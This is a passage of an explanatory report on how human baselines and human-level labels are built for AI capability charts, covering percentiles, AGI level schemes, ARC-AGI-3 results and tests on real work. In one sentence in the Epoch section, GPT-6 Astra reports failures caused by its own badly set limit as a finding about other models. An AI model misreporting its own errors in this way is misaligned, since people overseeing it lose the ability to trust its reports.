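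Students, colleagues and online volunteers are the easiest people to recruit for a real human baseline, but they are not typical of adults in general or of any profession. For a label such as "expert", the chart-maker should write down who qualifies before testing anyone, for example people with a licence and five years' work. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterwards that the people who did badly were not really experts.

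The number of people determines how precise a rank can be. If the model's true rank is $q$ and the sample has $n$ people, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

If a model is at the 50th percentile, comparing it with a random sample of ten people gives a 95% range of roughly 31 percentile points either way. The range narrows to 10 points with a hundred people and 3 with a thousand. High ranks also need large samples because a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the top 1%.

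Pay affects how hard people try, as it did with METR's contractors, and time limits affect what a test measures. One reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large health study, gives people two minutes for 13 questions, or about nine seconds each. The limit makes this partly a test of speed, but it hardly affects a language model that can answer in a second or two. A fair comparison might need another group of people with no time limit.

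Tools raise a similar problem. People take the bar exam without books, while GPT-4 had learned from a huge collection of text, which Martínez compares to taking the exam with the books open. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. They also point out that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. The chart-maker therefore has to give both groups the same conditions and choose conditions that suit the claim. For a claim about replacing accountants, both the accountants and the AI system should probably have spreadsheets.

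How individual results are combined or excluded can move the human line more than any of these choices. Suppose five people take a yes-or-no test, each gets 60% right, and their mistakes are independent. Their average is 60%. Taking the majority answer to each question gives 68%, and counting a question as solved if anyone got it right gives 99%. All three could appear on a chart as "human performance". Excluding people who give up also raises the success rate. If 20 people start a task, 8 give up and 9 of the rest succeed, the rate is 45% if the dropouts are counted and 75% if they aren't.

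Readers can judge these choices only if the chart-maker reports them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and which resources they could use. Developers should also report statistics on these people's results and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why and provide another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

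Leaving out the human baseline can be sensible. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for building financial spreadsheets, has no human pass rate, because the rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work before it was marked. Instead, it gives an estimate of how long each task would take a person. A chart based on it can't have a line marked "human", but the position of that line would have depended on an arbitrary time limit.

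### Levels defined by percentiles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to turn human percentiles into general levels. It rates AI systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task they can do). It compares them with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English.

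The last column of this table converts each level to a rank among all adults, assuming that one adult in ten has the skill and that everyone without it would score lower.

| Level | Required performance | Rank among all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 95th |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | 99th |
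| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | 99.9th |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | 100th |

Morris and colleagues originally called the fourth level "Virtuoso" and renamed it in a revision of September 2025, but the percentiles are the same.

Comparing models only with skilled adults stops a model from looking like an expert merely because most people never learned the skill. But the rating still depends on which skilled adults are chosen. GPT-4's bar exam score would be roughly Expert compared with February test takers, Competent compared with first-timers, and only Emerging compared with people who passed, even though all three groups have studied law.

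Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people are not skilled at drawing, so outperforming them is weak evidence of how it ranks among illustrators.

A general system must reach the required performance on "most cognitive tasks", but Morris and colleagues do not specify the tasks or the exact share, and they propose no benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of definitions of AGI, adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that no formal procedure governs changes to the levels. The framework therefore names levels of capability but gives no method for determining which level a general model has reached.

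Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a way to do this. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A model and a large group of people would take the same unpublished tests for each faculty, producing a profile of ten percentiles, each with an uncertainty range. However, they use a different reference population, a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, whether or not they have a particular skill.

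The choice of comparison group makes a large difference for specialist knowledge. If one adult in 200 is a lawyer, a model could know more law than 99% of the sample and still know less than every lawyer. That model would be near the top of Burnell and colleagues' scale for legal knowledge but below Competent on the earlier scale.

A profile also shows why an "average human" is hard to define. Burnell and colleagues consider a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so, since $0.5^{10} = 1/1024$. People who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, so the real share must be much higher, though still well below half. So matching the median in every faculty is a stricter standard than matching a typical person, who falls below the median in some.

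*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses another standard, the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult", and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% against it. These figures are shares of a total score, not percentiles, so they don't mean that GPT-5 does better than 57% of educated adults.

Reference populations can also differ within one chart. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure how far a model is from the human average in standard deviations:

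$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the model's score, $\mu$ is the human average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of human scores. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which gives $z = 1.99$. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, which gives $z = -1.02$.

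The two bars appear side by side but use different samples of people. The mathematics bar compares the model with people the paper treats as experts, and it would be much taller if the comparison were with ordinary adults. The paper also averages the two values to get 0.49, which doesn't measure the model's distance from any actual group of people. The example is only meant to illustrate the method, but anyone who copied it for a chart would need to use one population for all the bars or name the population under each.

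### Ranking questions against everyone alive

Romero and colleagues want to use the same reference population for every test, namely all the people in the world. If a share $p$ of them would answer a question correctly under exam conditions, the question's level is

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

where the base $B$ is the factor by which success becomes rarer from one level to the next. With $B = 10$, the levels are:

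| Share of people who would succeed | Level |
|---|---|
| everyone | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

A model that can reliably answer level-3 questions in some area does what one person in a thousand can do. The scale spreads out top performers more than percentiles do, because the 99th and 99.9th percentiles are a full level apart. Romero and colleagues treat it as a ratio scale. That is reasonable for rarity, but a step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 need not take as much extra ability as a step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

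The levels build on ADeLe, a method introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Each of ADeLe's 18 rubrics describes how much a question demands of one ability or type of knowledge, from 0 to "5+". A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question. In a classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. That question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. AI systems get ability levels on the same scales, so a system at level 2 on one scale should usually fail a question that demands level 4 on it.

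A rating of 4 doesn't reveal how many people could answer the question, however. ADeLe's rule of thumb was that each level is ten times rarer than the one before. To check this, Romero and colleagues collected questions with published human results from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science
- TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades
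- ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests
- the UK Biobank reasoning test
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions first used to study language models' reliability

None of these tests was taken by a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate the worldwide success rate on each question. The prompt contains the question and its answer, a description of the people who took the test, their success rate, and a description of the world population. The estimate takes into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. Suppose 60% of a group of pupils solved a problem about fractions, and the model estimates that 35% of all people would. With a base of 10, the level is $-\log_{10}(0.35)$, or about 0.46.

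To find the right base for each scale, Romero and colleagues selected the questions on which that scale had the highest rating. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line with slope $m$, which gives $B = 10^m$. The bases turned out to be very different:

| Scale | Fitted base | How much rarer success becomes over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (the amount of material in the task) | 32 | about 33,000 times |
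| Attention | 17 | about 4,900 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 times |
| Comprehension | about 1 | hardly at all |

A chart showing a model's original ADeLe levels side by side would therefore be misleading, because moving from level 1 to level 4 means something quite different for attention than for knowledge. Some of the fits are also doubtful. The line for understanding other minds slopes the wrong way, so questions with higher ratings seem easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions at the higher levels.

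All the bases depend on the language models' estimates of worldwide success. Romero and colleagues tested the method by giving five language models the results of one subgroup, such as women or older people, and asking them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's own success rate was used as the estimate.

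On TIMSS, where the subject matter and the countries vary more, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The estimated success rates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates, so by that measure the language models made the figures worse. Romero and colleagues expect better models to close the gap, but they also found that errors grew with cultural distance, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to represent the whole world.

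Even the ICAR result gives only modest support, because the subgroups were part of the groups whose results the models had to predict, and there is no worldwide sample to check the final step against. The logarithm also magnifies errors on hard questions. Estimating a success rate of 47% when the true rate is 50% raises the level only from 0.30 to 0.33, but estimating 4% when the true rate is 1% lowers it from 2 to 1.4. The errors are therefore most damaging at the top of the scale, where a chart-maker would want to place the best models.

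Even with better estimates, the scale could place an easy skill at a high level because few people have it. Fewer than a million people speak Basque, so a question that requires it would be close to level 4 even if any five-year-old in a Basque-speaking family could answer it. A model that answered it would match about one person in 10,000, but that would not be expert performance. For specialist knowledge, the label "1 in 10,000 people" describes only rarity. Measuring difficulty requires a comparison with people who have had the chance to learn the subject.

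## Putting human groups on the same scale as models

A score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little without knowing how other models scored. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to make the scale easier to read by adding lines showing how groups of people score. It took the method and data that Ho and colleagues had used for the index and added the human groups as test takers alongside the models.

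### Entering people as if they were models

Nothing in the method depends on whether a test taker is a machine. If scientists with PhDs score 81% on a benchmark, the lab can enter them as one more row in the table of scores, and the fit gives them a capability just as it does for a model. The lab sorted published human results into groups, which came out in this order:

| Group | Position | Human scores behind it |
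|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions. The domain experts and skilled generalists all have or are studying for PhDs, the experts in the subject of the question and the generalists in another subject.

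GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, between a domain expert and a committee of experts. The lab concluded that the best models had passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It forecast that they would match the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028.

As a rough conversion, one unit on the lab's scale is worth 20 to 24 points on the public index (ECI), depending on which models one uses to convert. That would put the top performers between 184 and 191. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, would be below them and above the committee of experts.

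Each line depends on two to four scores, and some of these are odd. The top performer combines two people, the best player on GeoBench and the Olympiad gold medallist who took the MATH test. The committee's 79.6% in finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. MMLU's creators estimated the experts' score on that benchmark from the 95th percentile of students' exam results. Both MATH scores come from problems of all levels, but the lab entered them as scores on the hardest level, which probably places these people too high.

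In a later version, the lab moved the gold medallist from "top performer" to "domain expert" and the MMLU estimate from "domain expert" to the best high-school students, without changing the scores.

One reader objected that models clearly hadn't overtaken average people, skilled generalists or experts, because all three groups are still employable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had done worse than the leading models. It had also warned that the result covers only closed-ended technical and scientific tasks. The reply is fair, but it's easy to read a line marked "domain expert" the way this reader did. "PhD scientists on GPQA Diamond" would be a clumsier but more accurate label.

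### Average people above experts

These positions come from 30 of the 38 benchmarks. When the lab used all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

The experts had mostly taken science exams, while most of the average humans' scores came from common-sense tests, which people find easy. Nine non-specialists averaged 84% on SimpleBench, for example, and three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a test of intuitive physics. Because models have done badly on these tests, the tests came out as very difficult in the fit, and the people who passed them came out very high.

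This made-up example separates two problems. Suppose models' results put a science exam at difficulty 1 and a set of picture puzzles at difficulty 4, both with a slope of 1. The last two columns show where each score would place the group.

| | Exam score | Puzzle score | Position from exam | Position from puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average people | 30% | 95% | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| Experts | 75% | 97% | 2.1 | 7.5 |

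The experts do better than average people on both tests. But if average people take only the puzzles and experts take only the exam, average people are at 6.9 on the scale and experts are at 2.1.

Giving both tests to everyone puts the experts back on top, but it doesn't make the positions meaningful. The least-squares fit places average people at about 6.3, which implies a score of over 99% on the exam, but they scored 30%. A single number can't describe their results because they find the exam hard and the puzzles easy, while the scale ranks the puzzles as harder.

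The lab tried something similar by filling in missing scores with its own estimates. Most expert groups moved back above the average humans, who were still higher than the lab thought they should be. The lab suspected the remaining error also came from missing data. More data would help rank the human groups, but the example suggests it wouldn't fix their positions relative to models.

### When people and models can share an axis

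A single axis gives each benchmark one difficulty for all test takers. People and models can therefore share the axis only if they find roughly the same tasks easy and hard.

Psychologists call the strict form of this condition measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in different groups. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, calls it necessary for valid comparisons between populations. For the index, it would mean that a benchmark has the same difficulty and slope whether one estimates them from people or models. If only the slopes matched, one could compare the gap between two models with the gap between two groups of people, but not say whether a model was above or below a group.

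Evidence is mixed on whether the problems people find harder are also harder for models. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems with the accuracy of language models and found a rank correlation of −0.52, where −1 would mean perfect agreement on the order. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short answers, found that items that human markers disagreed on were not reliably harder for the models. This is weaker evidence because disagreement between markers often comes from a vague marking guide.

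Romero and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that people's and models' errors correlate given a good measure of difficulty, and cite work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. This is compatible with the other findings. Longer sums are harder for both people and models, but sums may still be harder than picture puzzles for one group and easier for the other. A human line is therefore safer on a chart of one kind of task, such as METR's software tasks, than on a chart of general capability.

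The lab dropped eight benchmarks for this reason and kept those on which human and AI difficulty seemed to agree. This makes the comparison more sensible, but because the benchmarks were selected for that agreement, the neat order of the human groups is poor evidence that a single scale works for both people and models. People also did best relative to models on the dropped benchmarks, so leaving them out makes the crossing dates earlier.

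### Four axes instead of one

The lab's September 2026 version gives every test taker four abilities. It uses multidimensional item response theory, an extension of the one-axis method. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, one for each ability. To predict a score, the method multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results, subtracts the difficulty and puts the total through an S-shaped curve. The curve's lowest value is the score expected from random guessing. On an exam with four options per question, a test taker whose weighted abilities add up to exactly the difficulty should score 62.5%, halfway between the guessing score of 25% and 100%.

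Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not converge.

Fitting four axes takes far more data than fitting one, but the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test taker. Very different sets of axes explained these scores equally well, so the lab added two assumptions. Domain experts had to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and committees had to be at least as good as their members. The lab also assumed by default that each new model in a family improved on the last, though the data could override this.

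This version fixes the order of the human groups, so average people can't be placed above experts, and their correct order isn't a finding. The sizes of the gaps still come from the data, where there are any.

The case for several axes is strong. When the lab tested its predictions on scores left out of the fit, the four-axis version beat the single axis by about 30 times the standard error of the difference. These are its main results, from late August 2026:

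| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average humans, below experts | domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, hazardous biology and chemistry | above every group, with 85% to 95% probability | already passed |
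| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | about level with skilled generalists | committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | older question-answering tests | below people, but with no recent scores | none |

These results quantify how uneven the models' abilities are. The science result is less impressive than it looks because it depends heavily on breadth of recall. PhD chemists scored 43% on a test of hazardous chemistry and the best model scored 81%, but few chemists know every branch of their subject. On the science axis, every model since 2023 was above the human groups, including models that nobody would have trusted to do research.

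The lab ran the fit ten times, and four runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models had not yet reached average humans on fluid intelligence but were about to pass every group on agentic capabilities. Both placements fit the scores equally well, but their forecast dates differ by a few months to years. The six-to-four split doesn't mean the majority placement has a 60% probability of being right, since the split may only reflect where the runs started.

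The expert line for fluid intelligence has especially weak support. None of the lab's scores for domain experts come from ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three tests that best define the axis. The line's height depends on indirect evidence from other tests and on the assumption that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists. The "Spring 2027" date for crossing the line therefore depends on an expert level that nobody has measured directly.

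### The fluid-intelligence forecast and ARC-AGI-3

Results on a newer test give some idea of how accurate the forecast has been so far. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of short games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By 20 November, ARC Prize had published scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2.

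These scores depend heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, September's leading model, scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

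According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers it fair to use general-purpose settings open to all of a company's customers, but objects to software built for the benchmark. That seems right when comparing models with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other.

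ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they saw. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had solved, usually out of about ten. The human 100% therefore means that every game can be solved by somebody. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, so a typical person fails more often than not.

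momom2, a commenter on LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% and below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had picked a measure that guaranteed the result. The criticism is partly fair, because the figure for people describes a whole panel and the figure for AI describes one system. But it implies that the human mark was too high, which makes the later AI results more impressive. For an AI system, 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the median person who finished it. On the setup that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than that person on 96% of levels.

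These results make the lab's forecast look too slow. Astra came out within days of the forecast and beat the median successful player on a test designed to measure how people learn something new. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with the lab's figure of 60% for an average person. Both results also count against the four runs that put the best models below average humans.

Results from ARC Prize's games can't show when models will pass the expert line, because ARC Prize didn't test experts as a separate group. The games also require planning over many moves, so they may belong partly on the agentic axis. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

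### Scoring models as a percentage of AGI

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, instead puts a well-educated adult at the top of the scale and scores models as a percentage of that level. It scores them on ten abilities, worth 10 percentage points each, from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most major IQ tests.

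| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has parts with their own points. For example, avoiding made-up facts is worth 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval, and neither model earned any of those 4. The definition describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available, but two evaluators may arrive at different totals.

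Later models seem to have no official scores. The definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the original figures. A chart of the AGI score therefore has only two points.

### Is 57% more than halfway?

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition. The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If we treat the score as a distance and assume the same pace, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029.

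The profile shows what is wrong with that calculation. Twelve of the 30 points came from handling images and sound, a gain that can't be repeated once a model does both well. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, didn't improve, so extending its trend predicts no progress.

The total score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage would still get 9 points from those two abilities, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%.

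Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the equal weights and changes how they combine. With $s_i$ as the score on ability $i$ and $n$ as the number of abilities, the formula is

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give low scores more weight, and as $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any ability score is zero. Fourati averages the result over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

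Weak spots often limit what a system can do, but 24% is no better as a measure of distance to AGI. Fourati replaces zero scores with a millionth to avoid dividing by zero, and the result depends on that choice. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with a millionth but would be about 39% with a hundredth. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. By that standard, GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 would put it almost at AGI, whether or not it could form long-term memories.

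Other critics question the human theory behind the ten abilities, which describes how abilities vary together among people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts the theory as a way to choose varied tests but argues that this doesn't show that AI systems' abilities have the same structure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that tests designed for people aren't automatically valid for machines.

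The 100% mark is also not based on measurements of any human population. In *A Definition of AGI*, it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, from calculus to keeping a musical rhythm, and a typical university graduate would presumably score lower. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They say their weights are one of many possible configurations and warn that the total "could be misleading", since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile, which would take ten lines on a timeline instead of one.

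Khoja bases his forecast on the gaps in the profile. He expects ordinary engineering to close most of them, but thinks memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. He gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these figures.

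This is one person's judgement, but his threshold avoids the worst problem with the total. A model at 57% could score zero on as many as four of the ten abilities, but one above 95% is missing fewer than 5 points, so it must have more than half marks on every ability, including memory.

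## Checking a human-level label against real work

A model could score above 95% on *A Definition of AGI* and still produce work that an employer would reject, because the score measures separate abilities, not finished jobs. Most readers take a label such as "expert level" as a claim about jobs. Testing that claim requires giving a model tasks that employers pay experts to do, with the usual files and software. The people who normally accept such work should then judge the model's results alongside work by people, without knowing which is which, because they will reject some of the human work too.

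### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes a simple version of this test: choose tasks that people regularly do at work, see how well AI does them, and repeat as models improve. Epoch researcher Anson Ho started with his own job. AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to other work at Epoch, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results against requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer.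 It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard for employees.

A score of 65% doesn't put a model 65% of the way to doing the job. The requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and the employer needs all of them. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each:

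| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a task will probably miss several at once. But the table shows how models can improve steadily for a long time while finishing almost no work, and then suddenly finish a lot.

Fable 5.1 has already reached the threshold on one of Epoch's tasks. It can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch has partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Removing it makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but would be a mistake for a timeline chart, which would then leave out the tasks on which models had succeeded.

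### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare automatic marking with a professional's decision on the same work. SWE-bench Verified takes real problems from open-source projects and runs a set of tests on each model's solution. In the projects, a maintainer reads a proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the code.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, from five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have merged their solutions to only about 21%.

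That comparison is too harsh on the models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had really merged, and they accepted just 68% of those. Dividing by this human baseline gives

$$\frac{21\%}{68\%} \approx 31\%$$

which is still only a little over half the score from the automatic tests. Some of the rejected code broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem, and some worked but was badly written.

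METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on the models. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually get comments and try again, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write. The models' scores with maintainers also appeared to be rising more slowly than their test scores, but the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

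METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, gives an idea of how much work remains after the tests pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 problems. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that these would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original jobs took on average. If that rough estimate is right, these four solutions would still have saved a good deal of work.

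Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this error and found it in one of 27 problems, so it can't account for the gap in that study.

A newer benchmark, Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% for that model. This score isn't comparable with the 31% above because the tasks are different.

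### Messy tasks

METR's time-horizon tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder, such as surroundings that change during the task, limited resources, and single mistakes that ruin the result. They scored each task by how many it had. According to Second Thoughts, the average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

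Models did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin points out that none of the models in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But the messier tasks also tended to be longer, so models would have failed some of them anyway. Kwa and colleagues admit that they chose the 16 features partly because they expected early-2025 models to struggle with them, so the messiness scores are a weaker guide to later models.

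Progress was about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. This supports METR's trend within the range it tested, but a research paper is outside that range.

### Other kinds of work

A label based on programming may be badly wrong for other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons from published results on nine other benchmarks. The best models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, similar to their time horizons on METR's own software tasks.

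For visual computer use, which means operating ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model at the "100 minutes" mark on METR's chart would have had a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes for computer use. The horizons grew about as fast, though. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind.

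Part of the gap may have come from poor tools. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Anthropic now reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a later version of the test, so applying the 2025 ratio to current models would require measuring it again.

Progress in other fields came at different rates. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, and in January 2026 Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The method didn't work for questions about videos, because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

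Price also failed as a measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant relation to what clients paid, although one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and be harder. The result surprised METR because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own tasks, and Kwa's later note for METR still offers no explanation. A chart-maker can plot the share of the total fees a model earns, but has no grounds for labelling a model as "able to do $1,000 jobs".

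Occupation names can mislead too. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports that models succeeded less often on legal and IT tasks than on text tasks from construction and maintenance. A chart based on this result could place the models "above maintenance worker, below lawyer", even though they had done only the text tasks in maintenance work.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

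Two larger measures compare AI with professionals on complete pieces of work. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks that experienced professionals contributed from their own fields. According to Epoch AI, an expert sees the task and ranks two unlabelled results, one by a model and one by a person. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists the project count, fees and number of freelancers (358).

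| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 mainly digital occupations | 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total |
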